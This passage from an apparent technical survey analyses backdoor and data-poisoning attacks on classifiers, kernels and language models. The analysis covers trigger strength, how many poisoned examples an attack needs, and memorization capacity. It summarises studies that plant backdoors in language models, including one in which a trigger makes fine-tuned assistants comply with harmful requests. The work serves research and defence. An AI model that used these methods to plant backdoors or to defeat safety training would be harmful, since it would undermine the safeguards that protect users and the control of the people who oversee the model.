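Wang and colleagues extend Theorem 4 to models that generate an output Y from an input X. The model learns the whole distribution of outputs for each input instead of the probability of a label, and the attacker pairs X + η with outputs from a chosen distribution. By Theorem 5, if clean inputs do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. As before, no triggered input falls where clean inputs lie, so poisoning leaves the true output distribution for clean inputs unchanged and only learning error remains. The extension covers only this case of zero overlap, and there is no generative counterpart to the ln n threshold.

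They tested it on two kinds of model. The first was a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They trained it to draw MNIST digits from a class label. They also added an eleventh label, "10", and paired it with images of the digit 7 that had a square patch in the lower right corner. The mean squared error between the generated and intended images was below 0.01 for both the new label and the ten original ones.

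The second model was a Transformer trained to translate text. The attack inserted the word "Brunson" into input sentences and a chosen word into their translations. The chosen word appeared in over 96% of the model's translations of sentences containing "Brunson". The BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, fell by 0.3%.

Both attacks worked, but that is weak evidence for the explanation in Theorem 5, which is that backdoors succeed because the trigger uses a direction that clean inputs do not. Neither experiment varied how much clean inputs use that direction. A network that learns ten labels could presumably learn an eleventh even if the explanation were wrong. Inserting a word into a sentence also may not be equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the input. A more direct test would keep the attack the same and change only how often the trigger word occurs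 in clean text. If the explanation is right, a common word should damage ordinary translations or fail to trigger the backdoor, while a word that never occurs in clean text should trigger it without damaging them.

### Success that peaks at a finite strength

The theory and the MNIST runs both suggest that stronger triggers make better attacks, but *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* seems to reach the opposite conclusion.

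The model is the same as in the previous section's direction test, a linear classifier trained on two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ. Clean inputs with label y = ±1 have mean yμ. The attacker takes a share ρ of the training set from class −1, adds the trigger s·u to each input, where u is a unit vector, and changes the labels to +1. The victim's weights θ minimise the average loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖².

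The trigger alignment h_u, the average of uᵀθ, is how much one unit of trigger raises the score. The benign alignment h_μ, the average of μᵀθ, is the score of a typical clean input.

The earlier formula for the trigger alignment under squared loss left its constants unspecified. To fill them in, write R = (λI + τΣ)⁻¹, m = μᵀRμ and g = uᵀRu, where τ lies between 0 and 1 and corrects for limited data. If the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the class mean, as most directions are in high dimensions, then approximately

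h_u(s) = τρg·[1 + 2τ(1−ρ)m]·s / (B + Cs²),

h_μ(s) = [τ(1−2ρ)m + τ²ρ(1−ρ)m·g·s²] / (B + Cs²),

with B = 1 + τm and C = τρg·[1 + τ(1−ρ)m].

The benign alignment always increases with s. The trigger alignment increases at first, because a stronger trigger stands out better from the variation in the data. It then decreases, because a classifier that aims for a score of 1 on poisoned examples needs a weight of only about 1/s along a long trigger. The peak is at s² = B/C. When the poisoning ratio is small, the penalty is light and the clean variance along the trigger is v, this is approximately

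s = √(v/ρ),

or about 4.5 standard deviations at a poisoning ratio of 5%.

For other losses there is no closed form, but the trigger alignment still peaks at a finite strength. Under logistic loss, it decays at least as fast as (log s)/s as the strength s grows. With unlimited data, the classifier converges in the same limit to the one it would have learned without the poisoned examples. This happens because a strong trigger needs only a small weight to fit those examples. At strength 1,000, a weight of 0.01 along the trigger adds 10 to the score of every poisoned example, which makes their loss almost zero, and a weight that small barely affects anything else.

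The researchers tested this with logistic regression on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. They added a 2×2 trigger patch to the top left corner of 5% of the training images. They varied its strength from 0 to 1.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and repeated everything with 25 random seeds. As trigger strength increased, clean accuracy rose, while trigger alignment rose and then fell. These results were almost identical to those from artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance, and to the theory's numerical predictions. In a ResNet-18 trained with the same patch and poisoning ratio, also over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with trigger strength and attack success peaked at a finite strength.

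A larger h_μ improves clean accuracy by raising the signal relative to the noise in the scores. This noise comes from random components that θ contains because the data are limited. If θ pointed exactly along the useful direction, a larger h_μ would change nothing, since a linear classifier's decisions do not depend on the length of its weight vector. The paper estimates that the noise makes up 19.7% of the variance of the scores on the CIFAR-10 data, and the trigger component about 0.5%.

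### Training strength and test strength

All these experiments varied the trigger's strength in training but fixed it at 0.5 in testing. The researchers justify this by noting that an attacker may face limits at test time, such as the size of a sticker on a road sign, but can still choose any strength for the training examples. An appendix repeats the sweeps at other fixed test strengths and also connects the points where the two strengths are equal.

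Wang and colleagues use the same vector η in training and testing, so both strengths change together. The formulas show how much this matters. For a test trigger of strength t, the attack success rate is

Φ((t·h_u − h_μ)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If t is fixed, success follows h_u and eventually declines. If t = s, the trigger raises the score by s·h_u(s), which is proportional to s²/(B + Cs²) and never decreases.

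The table gives the results of the squared-loss formulas for the settings of the paper's simulation in the previous section, with a penalty of 0.5. The class mean has length 1, and the variance is 2 along the class mean and 1 in every other direction.

| Training strength | Trigger alignment | Attack success, test strength fixed at 2 | Attack success, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|---|
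| 1 | 0.14 | 62% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 72% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 69% | 94% |
| 8 | 0.14 | 54% | 99% |
| 16 | 0.08 | 40% | over 99% |

The classes overlap heavily in this example, so the classifier mislabels more than a quarter of class −1 inputs even without a trigger. With a fixed test trigger, attack success peaks at a training strength of about 2.5, slightly below the 2.8 at which trigger alignment peaks. When the training and test strengths are equal, success increases with strength throughout.

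Granziol and Flynn's earlier model of ridge regression gives the same picture in a simpler form. Their clean data are pure noise with variance 1 and labels unrelated to the inputs, and they use one strength for training and testing. As the penalty goes to zero, the average score of a triggered input is 2ρs²/(1 + ρs²), which always increases with s. The trigger alignment is the same expression divided by s, and it peaks at s = 1/√ρ. (The factor 2 appears to be a slip. The poisoned examples have the label +1, and a fit to them should not settle at a score of 2. Removing the class signal from the 2026 formulas gives the same expression without the factor.)

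A stronger trigger works better if the attacker can use the same strength at test time. If test strength is limited, success peaks and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, because training with a trigger far above that limit teaches the model to respond only to triggers stronger than the attacker can supply.

The first claim is proved here only for squared loss and a trigger nearly orthogonal to the class mean. In the earlier straight-line example, where the model had no spare direction, moving the poisoned points farther away ruined the clean predictions. For logistic loss, the decay rate is only an upper bound, so the score of a triggered input could keep growing with s, but this is not proved.

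The decline in attack success on the ResNet-18 at a fixed test strength also has more than one possible cause. The loss on strongly marked images may vanish early, as in the linear theory, leaving a small weight on the trigger. Or the network may learn a threshold detector that responds to a bright patch but not to a dimmer one. Testing one trained network with increasingly bright patches could distinguish the two, since the score would change gradually with a small weight and suddenly with a threshold.

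The claim that clean accuracy rises with trigger strength is also less general than the experiments suggest. The theory proves that the benign alignment rises, but accuracy rises with it only if the trigger adds little to the variance of the scores. In the simulation settings above, with 20% of the data poisoned, the trigger adds enough variance that clean accuracy falls from about 72% at a training strength of 0 to 70% at 2, before rising to 74% at 16.

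## How many poisoned examples are needed

All the trigger strengths in the last section depend on the poisoning ratio ρ, so an attacker can make up for fewer poisoned examples with a stronger trigger. How this tradeoff changes as training sets grow matters because an attack gets harder to mount on a larger dataset if it needs a fixed share of the data, but easier if it needs a fixed number of examples.

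### What the bounds allow

In Theorem 1, as the poisoning ratio ρ falls from 5% to 0.1%, the factor 1/ρ on the learning error for triggered inputs rises from 20 to 1,000, while the matching factor for clean inputs falls almost to 1. Lowering the ratio can therefore leave predictions on triggered inputs uncontrolled, though raising it can hurt predictions on clean inputs.

Wang and colleagues checked this on MNIST with BadNets, setting four pixels in the lower right corner to a brightness of 5 out of 255.

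| Poisoning ratio | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 91% | 42% |
| Triggered inputs given the attacker's label | 41% | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Poisoning 0.1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images (about 60) controlled 41% of triggered inputs, and poisoning 1% (about 600) controlled 92%. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% even when half of the images were poisoned. This agrees with the theory, because clean digits are dark in the corner where the trigger appears, so an ideal learner would keep its clean predictions at any poisoning ratio below 100%.

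The fall at the right of the table must be learning error. If the doctored images replaced clean ones, as they do in the theory, only about 600 clean digits remained at 99% poisoning. A network trained on 600 digits alone usually does much better than 42%, so the shortage of clean data cannot be the only cause. Presumably the target label dominated the training loss so heavily that the network learned to predict it by default.

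An experiment on a single dataset cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. The theorems of Wang and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because their asymptotic results assume a fixed share ρ and leave open whether an attack can succeed when ρ shrinks to zero as the data grow. They conjecture that the answer depends on the clean data and on the learner, and mention k-nearest neighbours, which predicts by a vote among the k closest training points.

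Suppose the trigger is so long that triggered inputs lie closer to one another than to any clean input. The poisoned points are then the closest neighbors of a triggered input, and the attack succeeds once they make up more than half of its k nearest neighbors. With k = 5, three poisoned examples are enough for a dataset of any size. But a good learner increases k as the data grow. In two dimensions, the rate that Wang and colleagues cite requires k to grow like √n, where n is the number of training examples. With k = √n, the attacker needs about 500 examples (0.05%) at n = 1 million and about 5,000 (0.005%) at n = 100 million.

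Their definition of success also sets a minimum expected number of poisoned examples. In their model, each training example is poisoned independently with probability ρ, so the training set contains no poisoned examples with probability about e^(−ρn), which is 37% at ρ = 1/n. When that happens, the victim trains a clean model, which will usually ignore the trigger. The risk on triggered inputs, averaged over training sets, can therefore match a clean risk of n^(−γ) only if e^(−ρn) shrinks at least that fast. This means the expected number of poisoned examples can't stay constant as n grows. It must grow at least like γ ln n, which is slow and gives about five examples for n = 50,000 and γ = 0.5.

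### Trading share for strength with an ideal learner

How much extra strength does a smaller share cost? For a learner that knows the poisoned distribution exactly, we can calculate it. Suppose clean inputs have variance 1 along the trigger, the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the class means, and there are no clean inputs of the target class nearby. (Such inputs would only help the attacker.)

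Let t be an input's position along the trigger, measured from the centre of the clean data. Clean inputs have density φ(t), the standard normal curve, and triggered inputs have density φ(t−s), where s is the trigger strength. The ideal learner gives the attacker's label where

ρ·φ(t−s) > (1−ρ)·φ(t), which simplifies to t > s/2 + L/s, with L = ln((1−ρ)/ρ).

Triggered inputs are centred on s with variance 1, so the attack succeeds on a fraction Φ(s/2 − L/s) of them. Setting this equal to a target success rate a and solving for s gives

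s = q + √(q² + 2 ln((1−ρ)/ρ)),

where q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability a. For a = 95%, q is 1.645. The same calculation gives the share of clean inputs that the ideal learner now mislabels, Φ(−√(q² + 2L)).

| Poisoning ratio | Strength for 95% success, in standard deviations | Clean non-target inputs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 5.1 | 0.03% |
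| 0.1% | 5.7 | 0.002% |
| 0.01% | 6.2 | 0.0002% |

An attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the training data from 10% to 0.1% needs a trigger only a third stronger, and the damage to clean predictions is smaller. This is because the tail of a Gaussian falls steeply. A slightly stronger trigger moves poisoned inputs to where clean inputs are a hundred times rarer, which offsets the hundredfold cut in poisoned examples.

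The formula also gives the smallest poisoned share that works at a given trigger strength. At 6 standard deviations, this share is about 0.03%, and at 8 it is less than one example in 100 million. Under this formula, an attack at fixed strength always needs a fixed share of the data, but for a strong trigger that share is too small to be a constraint. If clean data do not vary at all in the trigger's direction, the constraint disappears, as in Theorem 4.

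### The budget curve

The budget curve in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* describes the same exchange for two learners that are not ideal.

As in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, the data are two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance, and the attacker relabels triggered examples of one class. (The paper measures the poisoned share within that class, which is 2ρ when the classes are equally common.) The learner minimises squared error with unlimited data, and its score is

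f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's component along a direction u, which stands in for a feature that a network has learned. The analysis compares the linear case, where β is zero, with the case where u is the direction that overlaps most with the trigger when all directions are measured in units of the clean data's spread.

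Let s again be the trigger's strength in standard deviations of the clean data, and let S be the length of μ in the same units, so that a clean classifier is right with probability Φ(S). For a trigger that is orthogonal to μ in these units, and in the limit where ρ is small and s is large, the attack success rates are

linear: Φ(−S + ((1+2S²)/S) · ρs²/(1+ρs²)),

quadratic: Φ(−S + ((1+2S²)/S) · ρs⁴/(2+ρs⁴)).

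The fraction ρs²/(1+ρs²) also appears in Granziol and Flynn's ridge regression. To keep it constant as ρ falls, s has to grow like ρ^(−1/2), whereas in the quadratic case s only has to grow like ρ^(−1/4). If the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about three times as strong for the quadratic one.

The difference comes from how the learner detects the trigger. The linear classifier puts a weight proportional to ρs on the trigger direction. A triggered input lies a distance s along that direction, so its score moves by an amount proportional to ρs². The quadratic term has a curvature proportional to ρs², which is multiplied by s², so it moves the score by an amount proportional to ρs⁴. With s = 10 and ρ = 0.1%, ρs² is 0.1 and ρs⁴ is 10.

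Feature learning therefore reduces the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, because the detector has to point along the trigger. In d dimensions, a random direction that stays fixed during training has only about 1/√d of the maximum overlap with the trigger, which makes the quadratic term nearly useless. The alignment does not have to be perfect. If the attacker poisons 1% of one class, the quadratic detector dominates once the overlap reaches about a third of its maximum. Training the direction u by gradient descent along with the other parameters brought the overlap to between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum.

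In both cases, clean accuracy does not change to first order in ρ, because poisoning raises the error on one class and lowers it on the other by the same amount. Attack success has the same ceiling in both, Φ((1+S²)/S), however strong the trigger is. For S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93% and the ceiling is 98.5%.

The quarter-power law holds only in the limit and can be very inaccurate at realistic ratios. The table compares it with an exact solution of the same least-squares problem, for S = 3 and a 95% attack success rate. All the poisoned examples come from one class, so they are twice as dense among that class's clean examples as in the previous table, and the ideal learner's figures are slightly lower.

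| Poisoning ratio | Ideal learner | Quadratic, exact | Quadratic, limit law | Linear, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 16.9 |
| 0.1% | 5.5 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 52.5 |
| 0.01% | 6.1 | 16.4 | 15.3 | 166 |

The limit law underestimates the trigger strength an attacker needs because the squared feature also amplifies the natural variation of triggered inputs along the trigger. This matters most when the trigger is short and the target success rate is high. At 10% poisoning, the linear classifier is slightly easier to attack than the quadratic one. For a success rate of 60%, where the variation matters less, the exact strengths needed are about 2.5 at 10% poisoning and 4.3 at 1%, close to the quarter-power law.

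Feature learning keeps its advantage at small ratios after the correction. Attacking the ideal learner takes even fewer poisoned examples, since its curve rises more slowly than any power of 1/ρ. A feature of higher degree would presumably fall between feature learning and the ideal learner, but the paper does not analyse one.

In the main experiments, the researchers estimated the mean and covariance of pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then drew 10,000 training points for each pair from a Gaussian with those parameters. They searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% attack success. Over poisoned shares of 1% to 36% of one class, the fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2. These runs check the algebra and the effect of a finite sample, but they provide little evidence about images, since the training data came from the Gaussian model and not from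 the images themselves. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers trained the same network with its features nearly frozen and with its features free to change. The network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change, at every ratio tested, on all three image sets and on synthetic data.

The required strength is proportional to 1/T, where T is the length of a unit-length trigger measured in units of the clean data's spread. T is smallest in high-variance directions, so triggers in those directions require the most strength, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result on direction. The paper's remark that they require less strength contradicts its own formula.

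### One poisoned example

Peinemann and colleagues prove that a backdoor attack can succeed with one poisoned example, the minimum share of 1/n in a training set of n examples. Earlier proofs of one-example attacks assumed an attacker who knows the whole training set or its exact distribution. Theirs assumes an attacker who knows only a bound R on the length of clean inputs, the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its regularisation, the model architecture, and a bound B on the model's output.

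For a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, which penalises every example that lacks a sufficient margin, the argument runs as follows. The victim minimises ½‖f‖² + C·(sum of the losses), where f is the weight vector. At the minimum, f equals C times the sum of the label-weighted inputs that still incur a loss. Suppose one poisoned example of length r lies in a random direction and still incurs a loss. It contributes Cr² to its own score. Each clean input can reduce that score by at most CτRr, where τ is the largest cosine between the random direction and any clean input. In the worst case all n clean inputs push the same way, so the poisoned example is certain to reach its margin if

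Cr² − CnτRr > 1, or r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The proof works because τ is small in high dimensions, where a random direction is nearly orthogonal to almost every other direction. At test time, the attacker adds B copies of the poisoned example to an input, which raises the score by at least B, enough to outweigh any clean score.

This guarantee requires a very long poisoned example. For 1,000 inputs with 784 dimensions and C = 1, τ is about 0.16 with 99% probability, and the poisoned example must be about 158 times as long as the longest clean input. For 50,000 inputs, the factor is about 9,300. No valid image meets this requirement. One poisoned example remains enough as n grows only because its length grows slightly faster than n.

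Much of this growth comes from the worst-case assumption. The contributions of clean inputs along a random direction have both signs and mostly cancel, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed grows at a rate closer to √n. The budget curve for linear classifiers gives the same rate if we set ρ = 1/n.

If the clean data have no component along the attacker's direction, they do not counteract the poisoned example, so the required length is 1/√C regardless of the dataset's size.

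For linear regression, the attacker must produce an exact output value instead of a sign, and the theorem also assumes access to the trained model's predictions. For ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, the proof tracks the lengths and angles of inputs through the layers to show that the network eventually learns the poisoned example. The proof assumes very wide layers and weights that stay near their random starting values. Peinemann and colleagues say it is most relevant to this "lazy" regime, where features hardly change.

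The test-time step also relies on the networks having no bias terms (constants added at each unit). Multiplying the input to such a network by some factor multiplies the output by the same factor, so a large enough multiple of the poisoned example outweighs any clean input. The proof does not cover networks with bias terms or normalisation layers, which lack this property.

The experiments trained linear models and ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers on five classification datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a spam dataset, and two regression datasets. With one poisoned example, the models gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input, and clean performance dropped modestly in some cases. The poisoned example and the trigger were far shorter than the lengths at which the attack is guaranteed to succeed. In the CIFAR-10 task of separating vehicles from animals, with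 50,000 training images, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger added at test time was about four times as long as that image.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that a poisoned share of 1/n can be enough, but at a strength that many kinds of input do not permit. They say this resolves the question Wang and colleagues left open, but it resolves a related one, because their poisoned example is a single point the attacker chooses instead of an ordinary input with a trigger, and the test trigger can be much stronger than anything in the training set.

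### Language models and a near-constant count

The largest experiments on the number of poisoned examples concern language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size against data, so the larger models also trained on far more clean text. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

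Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how improbable the text is. An increase above 50 corresponded to visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase above 200, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining had assumed a share of 0.1%, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

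Model size and dataset size increased together in this comparison, so a larger model's greater ability to learn from few examples could have hidden dilution by the clean data. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of text. The number of poisoned documents again determined success. They trained 72 models in all, using three random seeds for each of 24 configurations.

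A second set of experiments continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and used a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. More poisoned examples were needed when they were concentrated in the same batches (the groups of examples that the model processes in one update). Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so the number of updates would matter as well as the number of examples.

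In another test, four fully poisoned batches were enough at each of three checkpoints, taken early, midway and near the end of the original training. With 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 examples, many more than the 250 that were enough for gibberish. The constant therefore depends on the behaviour and how the poison is delivered.

The third setting was fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

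These results are limited to simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent in particular situations, would need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The experiments therefore show what it takes to plant a backdoor, but an attacker would need more than that for the backdoor to remain in a finished product.

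### Constant count or constant share

The quarter-power law in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* does not predict the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor language models, though the paper offers it as a mechanism. Under the law, attack success depends on ρs⁴, where ρ is the poisoned fraction of the training data and s is the trigger strength. At a fixed trigger strength, twenty times as much clean data therefore requires twenty times as many poisoned examples. To keep the number at 250, the attacker would have to make the trigger about twice as strong, since 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1, but Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at every scale.

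Some theories fit better because of what they assume about the learner. In Granziol's formula for kernel ridge regression, the effect of m poisoned examples depends on m and the total penalty c. If c stays fixed as the data grow, five examples have the same effect in a dataset of any size. If the penalty is instead a fixed amount per example, c grows with the data and the effect depends on the poisoned share of the dataset. Peinemann and colleagues' required length of 1/√C is independent of the dataset size n for the same reason, since the victim's training objective sums the losses instead of averaging them. With an averaged loss, the required length would grow like √n.

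Training time has a similar effect. In Li and Liu's convolutional network, the number of steps needed to learn the trigger is proportional to 1/ρ, so if the number of steps is fixed, the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. But a language model passes over its text roughly once, so the number of steps grows with n, and the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, ρn. This extrapolates from a two-layer network, though it agrees with Souly and colleagues' observation that backdoors appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at every scale.

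| Account | What a fixed trigger needs as clean data grow |
|---|---|
| Ideal learner, linear classifier and quadratic neuron, if clean data vary along the trigger | A fixed share |
| Kernel ridge regression | A fixed count if the total penalty is fixed, a fixed share if the penalty per example is fixed |
| Li and Liu's convolutional network | A fixed share for a fixed number of steps, a fixed count if steps grow with the data |
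| Manoj and Blum's capacity theory | A fixed count |
| Feng and colleagues' band between the classes | A fixed count of points inside the band |
| Peinemann and colleagues | One example, of fixed length only if clean data do not use its direction |
| Adaptability hypothesis | No prediction |
| Wang and colleagues | No prediction for a vanishing share |

Manoj and Blum's count can still be large. In Peinemann and colleagues' summary, poisoning a linear classifier in d dimensions takes on the order of (d + 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where ε is the allowed error on triggered inputs and δ is the chance of failure. With d = 100 and ε and δ both at 5%, this is about 2,000 before constant factors, regardless of how much clean data there is.

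The statistical theory can also accommodate a constant count, because in the overlap formulas a clean example competes with the poison only if it lies where triggered inputs lie. If a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, a clean corpus of any size contains no examples of what should follow it. The clean data added in the fine-tuning experiments also lay far from the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues enlarged the dataset with harmless requests, and always included as many harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned ones.

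The test suggested earlier for translation models, which varies how often the trigger appears in clean text, would also check this interpretation. If it is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise in proportion to the number of clean documents that contain the trigger, and adding the same amount of clean text without the trigger should make almost no difference.

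## What the model contributes: capacity, kernel and regularisation

When no clean inputs lie in the same region as the triggered inputs, no clean example conflicts with the attacker's labels. The attack still succeeds only if the model changes its predictions in that region and nowhere else. Whether it does depends on which functions the model can represent and which of them training produces.

### Memorization capacity

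Manoj and Blum measure the room a learner has left once it gets all the clean data right. Take a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers, and a member h* that labels every clean input correctly. The class can memorise k sets on top of h* if there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, for each of the 2^k ways of giving every set one label, the class contains a classifier that

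- gives all inputs in each set the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which this works.

A clean input falls in a memorised set with probability zero. For a set to be memorised, the class must include one classifier that labels the whole set 1 and another that labels it 0, and both must agree with h* on clean inputs. They cannot both agree with h* on an input in the set, because they give it different labels. This is the zero-overlap case of Wang and colleagues' theory, with the added requirement that the class contains both classifiers.

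The memorization capacity measures the capacity a class has left after fitting the clean data. It never exceeds the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

For backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that a permitted trigger can produce when the attacker adds it to every input of the non-target class. If the capacity is at least 1, some trigger produces a set that the hypothesis class can memorise. The hypothesis class then contains a classifier that labels clean data correctly and gives every triggered input the attacker's label, so it fits the poisoned training set without error.

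A standard result in learning theory covers every classifier that makes no training errors, whichever one the learner picks. With enough poisoned examples, on the order of (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε, every classifier in the class that fits them gives the attacker's label to at least a share 1−ε of triggered inputs, with probability 1−δ. This formula does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the theory predicts that the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned ones. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

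Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if some classifier in the class fits the poisoned training set perfectly, however many clean examples the set contains. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets this definition, because every classifier that gives the attacker's label to all triggered inputs also misclassifies some share of clean inputs. A large enough clean sample includes some of those inputs, so the classifier cannot fit the training set perfectly.

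### A class with room and a class without

In the linear example, inputs have d dimensions but clean data span only an s-dimensional subspace, so the capacity is at least d − s, one backdoor for each unused dimension.

A linear classifier can contain a backdoor without changing its scores on clean inputs if those inputs leave a dimension unused. Suppose inputs have three coordinates. In clean inputs, the third is always 0, and the first is between 1 and 10 in absolute value, with its sign giving the label. A classifier with weight 1 on the first coordinate is then always right on clean inputs. Adding a weight of −11 on the third coordinate changes none of their scores, but a trigger that sets this coordinate to 1 lowers the score to at most 10 − 11 = −1, so every triggered input gets the negative label. A weight of +11 would make them all positive. By the same reasoning, data that fill 100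 of 1,000 dimensions leave room for at least 900 backdoors.

The attacker does not need to know which dimensions are unused, because a random trigger lies mostly in them when d is much larger than s. The part of a random unit vector inside the s-dimensional subspace has length about √(s/d), or 0.07 for s = 50 and d = 10,000. If this part is short compared with the distance from the clean data to the true boundary, the trigger does not change an input's true label. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works once d is large enough compared with s.

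Their example with zero capacity also uses linear classifiers, but the boundaries pass through the origin and the clean data fill a solid convex region. Any boundary other than the true one misclassifies the clean data in a wedge of that region. Only h* is therefore right on all clean inputs, and the capacity is zero because a single classifier cannot give a set both labels.

A capacity of zero rules out only a perfect backdoor, however. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and their label depends on whether they lie left or right of the centre. The attacker shifts some right-hand inputs 10 units upwards and labels them "left", at a poisoning ratio of 5%. Linear classifiers through the centre have zero capacity here, but the one with the fewest training errors tilts its boundary by about 5 degrees. It gives the attacker's label to about 95% of triggered inputs and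 mislabels about 2.8% of clean ones. (In Manoj and Blum's version, no input can lie outside the region that clean data fill, which excludes such a trigger.)

Capacity is therefore all-or-nothing, whereas the overlap between clean and triggered data varies by degree. Gaussian data have some density everywhere, so a constant trigger never moves them into a region where clean data have zero probability. Even so, a trigger of eight standard deviations can work almost perfectly.

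The theorem is also uninformative about large networks. Their VC dimension is typically in the millions, so the formula would require more poisoned examples than CIFAR-10 has images, while real attacks need a few hundred or fewer. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that arguments of this kind do not explain how neural networks generalise. With few poisoned examples, a network could fit the attacker's labels in many ways, only some of which would extend to new triggered inputs, and capacity does not determine which one training finds.

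### Two kernels with the same capacity

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* isolates the choice of kernel by comparing kernel regression under the neural tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel. With the Laplace kernel, the similarity of two inputs falls exponentially with the distance between them. Either kernel can fit any labels on any set of distinct training images, so a lack of capacity cannot protect either one from a backdoor.

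The task was to separate trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, and the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes. The researchers optimised the poisoned images separately for each kernel. On the data used for that optimisation, the neural tangent kernel gave the attacker's label to 100% of triggered images after training with one poisoned image, while the Laplace kernel did so for only 11% with ten. Clean accuracy was 93% for both. On new test images, the neural tangent kernel gave the attacker's label to 85.2%.

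The researchers attribute the gap to the kernels' shapes. With the Laplace kernel, a training example influences only nearby inputs, and if the kernel's range is very short, the prediction is the label of the nearest example. The neural tangent kernel instead grows roughly linearly far from a training example.

A three-dimensional example shows how the choice of kernel affects the reach of a single poisoned point. The first coordinate runs from −100 to 100 and represents the variety of the data, the second is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the third is 0 for all clean points. The trigger adds 1 to the third coordinate, and the training set contains one poisoned point, in the middle of the first coordinate's range. With the Laplace kernel, the prediction changed for one triggered point, and the poison had almost no effect more than 10 units away. With the neural tangent kernel, the prediction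 changed for every triggered point.

A linear model with enough weight on the third coordinate does the same. This may explain why backdoors work on images outside the training set. A local learner memorises the label "deer" for one marked truck, while a learner whose training examples affect distant predictions associates "deer" with the mark.

This matters for arguments that start from generic kernels. The adaptability hypothesis came from studying kernel methods, and Granziol's near-clone analysis uses a Gaussian kernel, whose influence fades with distance even faster than the Laplace kernel's. With these kernels, clean predictions survive because the poison is far away. Distance doesn't protect them under the neural tangent kernel, and in the three-dimensional example they survive because the trigger uses a direction that clean data leave empty.

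The search for poisoned images behind the Laplace result began from random starting points, so it may have missed images that would have worked. The result presumably depends on the kernel's range too, since a wider kernel lets an example influence more distant inputs. The difference in shape between the two kernels matters most when inputs differ in length, because the kernels generate the same space of functions on a sphere, where all inputs have the same length.

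The neural tangent kernel does not faithfully approximate a network either. The table shows how often a 34-layer network gave triggered test images the attacker's label after training on poisoned images optimised for the kernel. When trained without poison, the network gave that label to 5.5% of them.

| Poisoned images | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | 85.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
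| Network, same images | 11.0% | 35.2% | 72.1% | 90.7% |
| Network, ordinary poisoned images | 5.9% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 49.6% |

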